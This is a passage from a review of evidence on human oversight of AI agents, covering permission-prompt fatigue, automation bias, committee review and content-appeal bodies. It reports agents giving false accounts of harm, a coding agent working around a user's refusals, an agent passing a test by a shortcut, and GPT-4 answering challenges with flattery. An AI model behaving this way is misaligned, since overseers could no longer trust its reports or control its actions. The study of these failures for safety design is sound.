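Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the testers' rate. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one cause. Yan's participants had no other work to do, read plain-language descriptions and finished in about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions they saw were overreach, whereas each tester saw one dangerous command among routine ones.

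Screening by the model removed eight prompts without missing any overreach, but people with fewer prompts to review did not catch more of it. They blocked 53.9% of overreach, slightly less than people who saw every prompt, though a gap that small between groups of this size could easily be chance. The session was short, and fewer prompts might help more over a full working day, when fatigue has time to build up.

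Standing rules did worst. After statistical adjustment, people who set them blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who saw every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model screening, but that difference was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. They still felt about as much in control as everyone else. One weakness is that Yan recruited extra people for this group after the initial random assignment.

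The agent also phoned the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Among participants who saw every action, 30 of 34 approved the call. That counts as a failure to block overreach, but many of them may have been glad of the help. Yan measures whether the task authorized an action separately from whether the participant wanted the agent to take it. A low block rate is clearly bad when the action would wipe a database, but it is much weaker evidence about people's judgement when reasonable users disagree about whether the action was welcome.

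### Wrong advice and too little time

An approver often sees little more than the proposed action and buttons to approve or reject it. A committee would more likely receive a written analysis with a recommendation, which is closer to the situation in experiments with doctors.

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed twenty hours of training in using and criticizing AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received sound advice. The adjusted difference was 14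 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors who received the errors got their first-choice diagnosis right 76% of the time, compared with 91% in the other group.

Participants did not have to follow the advice or even read it. About 70% in both groups chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes medical research for doctors. They averaged twelve and a half minutes per case, far more than people usually spend on a permission prompt. A committee with time to read the papers could still adopt an agent's mistake, especially if its members read the recommendation first.

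The effect can be much larger when the advice has earned people's trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

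Wrong advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation in which wrong advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals below their baseline. Spatola (2026) describes a similar effect in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. Over time, people in his experiments came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their thinking, and later missed even obvious errors. Spatola's article gives no sample or effect sizes, so it adds little to the radiology figures. The pattern is still a concern for a committee, because members have good reason to trust an agent's next action if it was right in its first thirty cases.

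There is less evidence on deadlines. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, with and without time pressure. They made their own estimate before seeing an AI system's advice. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to the system's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38, or about 7% of the 560 assessments.

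Time pressure left that 7% unchanged, but the experts' errors appeared to become more severe. After filtering, the researchers had too little data for their planned statistical test, so this is only tentative evidence. If the same happened in a committee, counting wrong decisions would not show the harm done by hurrying. The 7% is not comparable with the radiology result because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right.

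### Arguing with the system

In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Kellogg, Randazzo and colleagues found that questioning the AI system was a poor defence against bad advice for 72 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment, and the researchers analysed all 4,339 prompts.

Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that GPT-4 defended its original recommendation when consultants challenged it. It first added statistics that supported its conclusion. When consultants pressed further, its replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. If they continued, it used an even wider range of rhetorical techniques.

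This finding comes from observing conversations, not from testing the effect of pushing back. The consultants chose when to push back, and may have pushed hardest where the recommendation was most open to dispute. Walsh does not say how many of them changed their minds. Downes, who writes about education technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business case may not have had a correct answer. If it did not, firmly defending one option was not necessarily a mistake.

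That objection makes the study more relevant to dilemmas, which also often lack an agreed answer. A committee that questions the agent about its proposal may hear an increasingly polished case for one side. Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat. In the hospital example, that would mean phoning the clinic and the other hospital instead of asking the agent whether it is sure.

### Measures to restore attention

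A warning about the specific case can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, another preprint, tested 72 physicians with AI training on six cases, again with serious errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, as well as an accuracy score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The accuracy score was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

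The interval is wide, so the true benefit could range from trivial to nearly as large as the harm in the earlier trial. The cues also worked by telling physicians where to look, not by making them more vigilant in general. Telling them where to look requires other models that can recognize the error. Three models could probably spot a wrong drug dose, but an accuracy score has no clear meaning for a dilemma.

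People also rely less on an AI system if they have to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation, according to experiments cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI systems that look for security flaws in software. The paper also cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it only when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. The pathology experts had made their own judgement first, which may partly explain why they rarely gave up a correct one. A committee could easily have each member write down a view before opening the agent's recommendation, but this is less practical for someone with hundreds of prompts to answer in a day.

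Mitchell and colleagues propose several other measures for people who oversee agents. Reviewers would answer short questions before an important approval, such as what assumption it rests on. They would also take compulsory breaks and rotate between tasks, and no one would give an approval they benefit from. The proposals draw on research into other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on agent overseers. The experiments above did not test them either, nor did they test a forced delay before the approve button becomes active. A delay does not guarantee that the reviewer thinks about the decision, and the doctors in Pakistan followed wrong advice with minutes to spare. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, so people might look for ways round such measures.

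They also suggest planting known errors among an agent's proposals and giving reviewers a break or retraining when they miss them. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can expose poor review across a thousand people, but they are less useful for monitoring one person who already catches few errors. A reviewer who catches 17% of dangerous commands has a 16% chance of missing ten planted ones in a row, and one who catches 5% has a 60% chance, so ten straight misses would not reliably distinguish a tired reviewer from a fresh one. If reviewers normally caught 90%, two straight misses would be a much clearer warning, because they would happen only 1% of the time.

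### Five reviewers instead of one

Everyone in these experiments decided alone. None of the experiments put a committee in charge of live agents or compared a deliberating group with individuals facing the same deadline.

Anthropic's figures at least give a starting point. Suppose five people each have a 13.6% chance of noticing a dangerous command, independently of one another. The share of dangerous commands they stop then depends heavily on the voting rule. If a majority must object, they stop only 2%, far fewer than one person would. If a single objection is enough, they stop 52%.

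Discussion could bring a majority vote close to the 52%. Once one member points out that a command deletes the customer database, the others can see it too. But members may also pay less attention because they expect someone else to check, or a confident colleague may talk the member who noticed the danger out of objecting. The five would probably also tend to miss the same commands, since the testers' results suggest that some dangerous commands are harder to notice than others. An experiment could measure these effects by giving the same sequence of cases to individuals, to groups that vote without talking and to groups that discuss. It would need to keep total staff hours equal.

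Even if the discussing groups clearly did better, that would not show how well they handle dilemmas. A member who notices a destructive command can prove it to the others by reading it aloud, but there is no such proof for the answer to a dilemma.

### Planting a dilemma

Anthropic used planted commands to measure how well people detect clear danger. The same method could test whether reviewers recognize a dilemma. A researcher could plant the request to divert the last twenty doses among a night's routine cancellations, then count how many pharmacists escalate it instead of clicking "approve" or "refuse". Escalating is the right response at this stage, even if nobody agrees on where the drug should go. The researcher could also compare pharmacists who had already answered sixty prompts with colleagues at the start of a shift, provided they were assigned to the two groups at random.

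The count would not measure how well the committee then decides. A hurried panel might reach the same ruling as a careful one without asking how long the patients could wait.

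## Records and interviews from deployed agents

People who use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to data Anthropic published in August 2026. These people were doing their own work, whereas the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment had little to lose from a careless click. But the records don't show which approvals were mistakes, because nobody planted known errors. Nearly all of this evidence is about one person supervising an agent, not a committee judging a dilemma.

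### What a 97% approval rate can mean

A high approval rate alone is not enough to show that users approve requests without reviewing them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of which are dangerous. A careful user refuses those ten and twenty others that seem unnecessary, while a careless user refuses thirty at random. Both approve 97% of requests, but the careful user stops every dangerous action, while the careless one has about a 74% chance of stopping none.

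The settings people choose are better evidence that review has lapsed. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this setting unsafe in most situations. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. At least 48% of those users had a rule that allowed practically any command.

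These users decided in advance not to review actions, rather than losing concentration partway through. Some had a good reason, since an agent working on a disposable copy of a project can do little damage, but Anthropic does not report how many of the sessions without prompts ran that way. Others wanted to avoid the prompts. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions, because permission fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. With the prompts off, a user catches no dangerous actions at that stage, while even the exhausted reviewer in Turan's simulation catches 20% of them.

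*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier approval rate of 93% for the same product. If the two figures are comparable, the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3%. Standing rules should raise the refusal rate, because they remove routine requests and leave the more questionable ones for the user. Better agents or less attentive users could explain the fall.

### Prompts and plans

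Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and rejecting it takes little effort before the work has started, so the 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't measure how often users catch danger. Still, the gap shows that people who almost never refuse a single command will often disagree with an agent once they can see what it is trying to do.

In the hospital example, the night pharmacist might see a prompt to cancel one delivery. In a plan, the pharmacist would read that the agent intends to break a contract with a clinic and send the last twenty doses to another hospital. The pharmacist is much more likely to recognize a dilemma in the plan, and a committee could review one plan but could never review two hundred separate steps.

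Rejecting a plan also rules out more than refusing a single command. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent eventually stopped making requests and continued the work another way, and the programmer couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. Salerno's team recommends that tools let users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach.

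An agent may not follow its plan, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed it would. Circumstances can also change after approval. At 6 p.m. the pharmacist would have approved a plan to deliver twenty doses to the clinic, but the message from the other hospital arrived nine hours later. Approving plans is therefore safe only if the agent must check with the approver again when something important changes.

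Mitchell and colleagues suggest another option, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together for review. This makes related actions easier to judge, but it suits only work that the user can undo. In an experiment cited by Salerno and colleagues, 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the final result, since an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Their preference is not evidence that intermediate checks help people catch more errors.

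### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how often serious harm occurred under manual approval and under the classifier. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, taken only from account holders who had agreed to share their data. A language model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of the harm. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

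Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions reviewed by the classifier. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not show how common serious harm is across all sessions. If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of classifier sessions, about six in 10,000 manual sessions and seven in 10,000 classifier sessions would contain serious harm, making the classifier slightly worse. Anthropic does not report what share of each group its system flagged, so the real difference could be larger than the published one, smaller, or reversed.

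Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode did not become the default until August. Those who chose auto mode may have been more skilled or may have worked in better-protected environments. But auto mode also lets an agent work longer without interruption, which gives it more opportunities to do harm in a single session. It is hard to say which way these differences bias the result.

The 6.3% is too low if the grading model sometimes treated approval as a request, since a user who clicks "approve" on a harmful command has authorized it but has not necessarily asked for it. Some of the manual sessions may also have contained standing rules, which could have let a harmful action run without anyone seeing a prompt. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is safer than a person. It is stronger evidence that serious harm still occurs in sessions where a person is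 supposed to approve the agent's actions.

### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covered millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's models in other software. A summary on the website jc-aiwiki gives the main figures. Use of automatic approval rises from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more. The interruption rate also rises, from 5% among people with about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

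Experienced users may be using their attention better by watching for signs of trouble instead of checking routine steps. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* supports this reading. It reports that they interrupt more often when something seems unusual. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners likewise said that they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary.

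The same figures could also mean that users have lost some oversight. Users who approve each action can stop an agent by refusing a request, so they have less need to interrupt it. With automatic approval, they can only stop the agent mid-task by interrupting it, so interruptions could become more common even if users catch fewer problems overall. Some interruptions also have nothing to do with safety, such as when a user adds a detail they forgot to mention.

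The February figures show only how often people stepped in. To choose between the interpretations, a researcher would need to know how many harmful actions each group stopped and how many it missed.

Even well-aimed interruption works only against harm that develops slowly. A person can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, but deleting a folder may take less than a second. The typical stretch of work in Claude Code lasts 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki, so a person could plausibly watch all of it. The longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

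The figures on automatic approval may not show how any one person changes. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, according to Anthropic's text as reprinted in The Greek Courier (2026). The study appeared on 18 February, so anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted to give it more autonomy from the start. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code asks for manual approval by default, so some of the rise may come from people adjusting the product to their preferences.

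### What overseers say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission prompts. Respondents could choose several answers to some questions.

| How practitioners say they handle agents' requests and reasoning | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
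| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Sometimes skip or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning | 42.1% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. About 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read requests carefully. Some may count checking one telling detail as close attention, since 31.8% said they check which file a request names and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title.

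The interviews suggest several reasons for skimming. One practitioner described a lack of capacity: "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". The same person had worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast tool. A third said they had three hours to deliver something, read none of the code, and shipped it once a test worked.

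These problems need different remedies. Fewer prompts would mean less to review and less clicking, and a later deadline would give people time to read. Neither would do much about a learned expectation that requests are harmless, and rest presumably wouldn't either. Approval fatigue seems to be partly a reasonable habit that becomes dangerous when an unusual case arrives.

Software can enforce some limits at any hour, without human attention. These include two from the survey, in which 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56.1% said they would never grant it full administrative control of a computer. But an action can be allowed without being one the user wants. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. The agent stayed within its permissions, so no prompt would have warned the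 user.

### Confident reviewers who miss the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) begins with interviews in which 12 regular users of AI recalled accepting its output without proper checks. One gave an agent a task and watched YouTube until it finished. Another started checking again only when the AI cited an article that did not exist. Several did not notice they had stopped checking until something went wrong.

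The researchers then observed this in a controlled study. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made automatic checks fail and display a comment about the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

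Reviewers fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. In 79% of the attempts where they missed or failed to fix it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they failed as when they succeeded, so asking reviewers whether they feel sure would not identify the bad reviews.

Few of the failures came from relying on the required check alone, which participants did in six of the 71 attempts. In 23, they made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In five more, they tested for a plausible problem that was not the real one. In another five, they got a result that exposed the defect but misread it, and in four they recognized the defect but failed to fix it.

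General checks can miss defects specific to a task. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero, but to think of that test, the reviewer has to ask what could go wrong with this particular task. An organization that measures oversight by counting checks would give high scores to many of the people who missed the defect.

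Time spent on a task was a better sign than confidence of whether participants had caught the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the difference must come from the time it took to fix the defect.

A visible failure seemed to restore participants' attention only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious one, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so it needs a larger study. If the effect is real, planting an occasional error to keep reviewers alert would do little, because one normal task might be enough for their attention to lapse again.

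The 39% figure depends heavily on the tasks chosen, because success ranged from 8% on the hardest defect to 75% on the easiest. The participants were aged 19 to 35 and were working on other people's code, and at least one said the low stakes had made extra checking seem unnecessary.

### A right answer by the wrong method

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a harder kind of case than a silent defect, which at least has a correct fix. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test whether coding agents can do ordinary laboratory work. Their report gives a few detailed cases and does not measure how often oversight succeeds.

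In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to average the data for each fly, then average across flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

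Another case involves two programming languages, one that counts from zero and one that counts from one. If an agent overlooks the difference, every label on a video of a walking fly shifts by one frame, but the resulting graph still looks plausible. The lead researcher could quickly test such graphs by checking that the fly's left and right legs moved in opposite rhythm. That test catches a badly wrong analysis, but a one-frame shift could easily pass it.

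The team also argued about how much of the scientific method to write into an agent's instructions. An agent with detailed instructions might only be assembling a solution the scientists had already supplied. When the instructions were sparse, it had to choose more of the method itself, which made its assumptions easier to see. The project's supervisor asked what the team would count as cheating.

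This case is the closest to deliberative oversight in the records and interviews. A group of people with different expertise weighed reasons about what standard an agent's work should meet, a question that no automatic check could settle. But they could rerun the tests as often as they liked, and no agent or patient was waiting for the answer. The case supports using a group to set standards in advance, but it is not evidence that a group can rule on a live case in time.

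Reviewing agents' records takes a lot of reading, even after the event. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. At 240 words a minute, one person would need about half an hour to read them, and a committee of five would need two and a half hours of staff time before discussion began. A summary written by the agent would be quicker to read but might leave out a shortcut the agent took that the committee needed to see.

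### Whether oversight erodes the skills it needs

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument extends a 1983 observation about industrial automation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to take over in the rare cases it cannot handle.

Applied to agents, the argument is that a programmer who delegates coding gradually loses the knowledge needed to spot bad code, and a beginner may never acquire it. Both then judge the agent's work by surface signs, such as a fluent explanation or a passed test, and approve more of it. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success and train the next agent on them, they reward plans that are easy to approve rather than plans that would survive scrutiny. The next agent's mistakes would then be even harder to notice.

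The first step has some support. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on skill loss among people who use AI heavily, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. But writing essays is a different task from supervising agents, and a brain measurement does not show whether someone would miss an error.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested parts of the argument more directly. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, but the pattern fits the claim that a reviewer needs to know the work.

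The study offers less support for the claim that using agents erodes this skill. People with more experience of agents were no worse at fixing defects than people with less. However, a group of 36 is too small to rule out a moderate decline, and good programmers may use agents more, which could hide a decline. One graduate student said in an interview that "my coding skills are getting rusty", but this is one person's impression.

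Other findings that seem to support the argument are mostly about attention. A third of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues had become less careful with permission prompts, but they may still have been able to judge them as well as before. The difference matters because a break may restore attention within an hour, while a lost skill takes months of practice to rebuild. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both breaks and regular work without AI. To test whether the unaided work is necessary, researchers could randomly assign some reviewers to do part of their work without AI, then compare how many planted errors each group catches after a year.

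Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions the user must authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Participants in the Python study did improve, fixing 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, but between rounds they saw which of their solutions had failed, and one began to suspect a trap. In ordinary work, a person who approves a silent error may never learn of it. Reviewers will probably adapt only if someone finds the errors and tells them.

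Mitchell and colleagues argue that better records and explanations would help but would not solve the problem. The survey suggests one reason. Although 57.9% of practitioners want a lasting record of what agents do, 42.1% already skip some of the reasoning that agents display. A record is still useful to someone who investigates later, even if the person approving the action never opens it.

No study has tested the last part of the argument, that approvals from tired reviewers train agents that are harder to oversee. Salerno and colleagues raise a related concern about tools that learn a user's preferences from past decisions. If a programmer clicked "allow" fifty times because of a deadline, the tool might wrongly infer that the programmer wants such actions to go ahead without approval.

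### Harm that nobody has noticed

People can deliberate about a case only after someone has noticed it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that misused their access to files. Most came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. The researchers classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then checked its labels.

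In the reports that showed how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, acknowledged the harm and apologized in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. An organization that relies on agents to escalate their own mistakes would therefore miss most cases like these. Agents could also fail to escalate dilemmas, because an agent that treats a request for scarce medicine as an ordinary change of address has no reason to stop and ask.

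Users did better in the reports that mention whether they noticed the harm. They noticed it immediately in 83% of cases and later in 10%, and remained unaware in 8%. People who never notice a harm cannot report it, and the 8% of cases are known only because security researchers reported them. The true share of unnoticed harm is therefore probably higher, perhaps much higher.

Late discovery matters because the damage is often permanent. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the files, 40% involved lasting loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

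A permission prompt often lacks the information a reviewer needs, so better attention would not prevent all of this. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine command to build a program. If the project contains a malicious component, the command can also read the user's private keys and change the computer's settings. The prompt shows none of this, so even a rested, skilled reviewer would approve it.

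Zhong and colleagues propose a file system called YoloFS, which keeps an agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them. The agent can keep working in the meantime. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In eight, agents detected and reversed the damage themselves. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, and YoloFS held them for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and interrupted the user less.

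Holding an agent's changes for review gives people time and lets them see what a command did rather than what it was called. It cannot take back a password that the agent has already sent to someone else, and reviewers still have to work out which changes raise a dilemma.

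## What happens to committees, courts and examiners under heavy caseloads

No committee has overseen AI agents for long enough to leave a useful record. But appeals bodies, universities, courts and patent offices have all received more cases than they could examine carefully. Some pick out a few cases or let applicants wait. Others have to decide every case, so they spend less time on each and more often make the decision that takes the least work.

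Part of this record is about groups that weigh hard cases, and the rest is about individual examiners, judges and doctors.

### The Oversight Board's share of appeals

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to rule on disputed decisions about what users post. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company. It had 23 members in 2022 and can change that number to suit its caseload.

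The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, 33% more than in 2023, and issued 65 decisions, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. That is about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. One decision can cover several posts, so the share of posts reviewed is slightly higher. For example, the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists a 2026 decision on five appeals about slurs used in a positive sense. In 31 of the 65 decisions, Meta had already admitted and reversed its mistake. The other 34, which settled disputes that were still open, amount to about one for every 16,400 appeals.

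Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), a committee of at least three members sets the criteria for choosing cases, such as importance and value as a precedent. Staff sort the appeals and prepare a selection, and the committee picks cases by majority vote. Each chosen case then follows one of three routes.

| Route | Which cases | Who approves the decision | Time allowed | Decisions in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
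| Standard | Disputed decisions the committee selects | A panel of five, after the whole Board has reviewed the draft | Up to 90 days to select, then a target of 90 days to decide | 32 |
| Expedited | Urgent cases with real-world consequences | A panel | 30 days at most | 2 |
| Summary | Cases in which Meta has reversed itself | A panel | Set by the Board's co-chairs | 31 |

A standard case can take six months. The panel can consult outside experts, every member has to vote, and a majority of the Board can send the case to a new panel. Each of the 23 members sits on about seven standard cases a year, based on 32 panels of five. The Board could add members and run more panels, but each member would then have more drafts from other panels to review, which limits how far a committee can grow if the whole body reviews every case.

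The expedited route avoids that step. When the Oversight Board introduced it in early 2023, it expected to publish some rulings within 48 hours of accepting a case. To do so, it gave up public comments and agreed to decide on whatever information it had. Even 48 hours would be far too slow for the hospital's 4 a.m. van. The Board also can't use the route unless Meta refers the case or consents to the faster review. If the operator of an AI agent had the same power over an emergency panel, the panel would see only the urgent cases the operator wanted it to see.

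Meta can also refer a standard case that it considers "significant and difficult". The Oversight Board defines a difficult case as one that raises questions about current rules or their enforcement, with strong arguments on both sides. That definition is close to that of a novel dilemma. Meta referred eight cases in total in 2024. With billions of users on its platforms, it must have met many more hard cases, so the number mostly reflects what the company chose to refer. The other 558,000 or so appeals came from users who objected to a decision.

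### What the Board achieves without ruling

Shortlisting a case is sometimes enough to get a mistake corrected. By early 2023, the Oversight Board had published 35 case decisions, while Meta had reversed itself in around 80 cases that the selection committee had shortlisted. A second look by Meta's staff apparently exposed many errors the first review had missed. The Board chose these cases because they looked important, so the reversals do not show how often Meta is wrong in general.

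The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules, and one change can affect far more posts than a ruling. Social Media Today makes this point in defence of the Board's 53 decisions in 2023. In 2024, the Board advised Meta to stop automatically removing posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed" (roughly "martyr") to refer to people on the company's list of dangerous individuals. According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, this word had caused more removals than any other. After Meta adopted most of the advice, the number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5%. The Board compared two periods rather than two groups of users, so other events could have contributed to the rise.

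The Board's claim that Meta has implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations is generous. According to the more detailed count in the Board's annual report, published information confirmed that Meta had fully implemented 60 recommendations and partially implemented 47, together about a third of the total. Much of the rest is still in progress or is supported only by Meta's own statements. A committee that oversees agents through general rules would also need a way to check whether their developers follow those rules.

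Meta decides whether a post stays up during the months the Board spends considering it, and that interim decision can do most of the harm. Meta's cross-check programme, for example, gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal. The Board found that posts that broke the rules stayed online for days during this review, when they spread fastest, and that backlogs kept some up for weeks or months. After the Board criticized this, Meta reported that 90% of the reviews created in the first half of 2023 took 96% less time than reviews in the previous half-year. The Board shortened waits far more by examining how the queue worked than it could have by deciding a few of the cases in it.

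### More decisions, but fewer examined cases

Appeals Centre Europe reaches decisions in a much larger share of its cases. It settles disputes between users and social media platforms under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Its decisions do not bind the platforms. According to its *Transparency Report*, it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and found 12,400 eligible. By the end of March, it had decided 10,285.

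The Centre ruled for the user by default in 7,378 of those decisions, or 72%, without examining the disputed content, because the platforms had not supplied it within 30 days. Reviewers examined the content in the other 2,907 cases, about one in eight of all disputes received. That share is still roughly a thousand times the share that the Oversight Board decides.

One reason is that the Centre asks a narrower question. Its reviewers check whether a platform applied its own rules correctly, taking human rights into account, and don't normally decide what the rules should be. Even so, decisions took an average of 65 days. Up to 30 of those days could be spent waiting for the platform, so faster reviewers would remove only part of the delay.

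The default rule, meant to protect users, often achieves little. The Centre received over 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts and could examine the content in fewer than 150. The other users may have won by default without getting their accounts back, because a platform can ignore the decision. Platforms may also fail to carry out decisions made after a review of the content. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups and knew of only a handful that had been carried out.

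A committee overseeing agents would similarly depend on the operator, since the operator holds the agents' records. A default against the operator would be a strong incentive to supply them if it stopped the agents. Without the power to stop them, the committee could report thousands of decisions without changing what the agents did.

The number of eligible disputes the Centre received each month also rose ninefold in eleven months, from 177 in April 2025 to 1,595 in March 2026, partly because it expanded to cover Instagram and suspended accounts. About 2,100 eligible disputes were still undecided at the end of March. The 65-day average is within the 90 days that European law normally allows, but it leaves limited room for another surge.

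### Ethics boards and their three routes

Research ethics boards review studies involving people before the studies begin. In the United States, federal regulations known as the Common Rule sort these studies by risk, so that a full committee does not have to discuss every questionnaire.

Some low-risk studies, such as many anonymous surveys, are exempt from board review, although a staff member usually confirms the exemption. Expedited review covers minor changes to approved research, as well as minimal-risk studies of the types on a published list. The chair or an experienced member can approve these alone. Other studies go to a meeting attended by most of the board's members, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific.

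"Expedited" refers to the smaller number of reviewers, and the regulations set no deadline. They also let only the full board reject a study, which protects researchers from a refusal by one person. A committee that oversees agents might want the opposite, where one person can stop an action but only the group can allow it.

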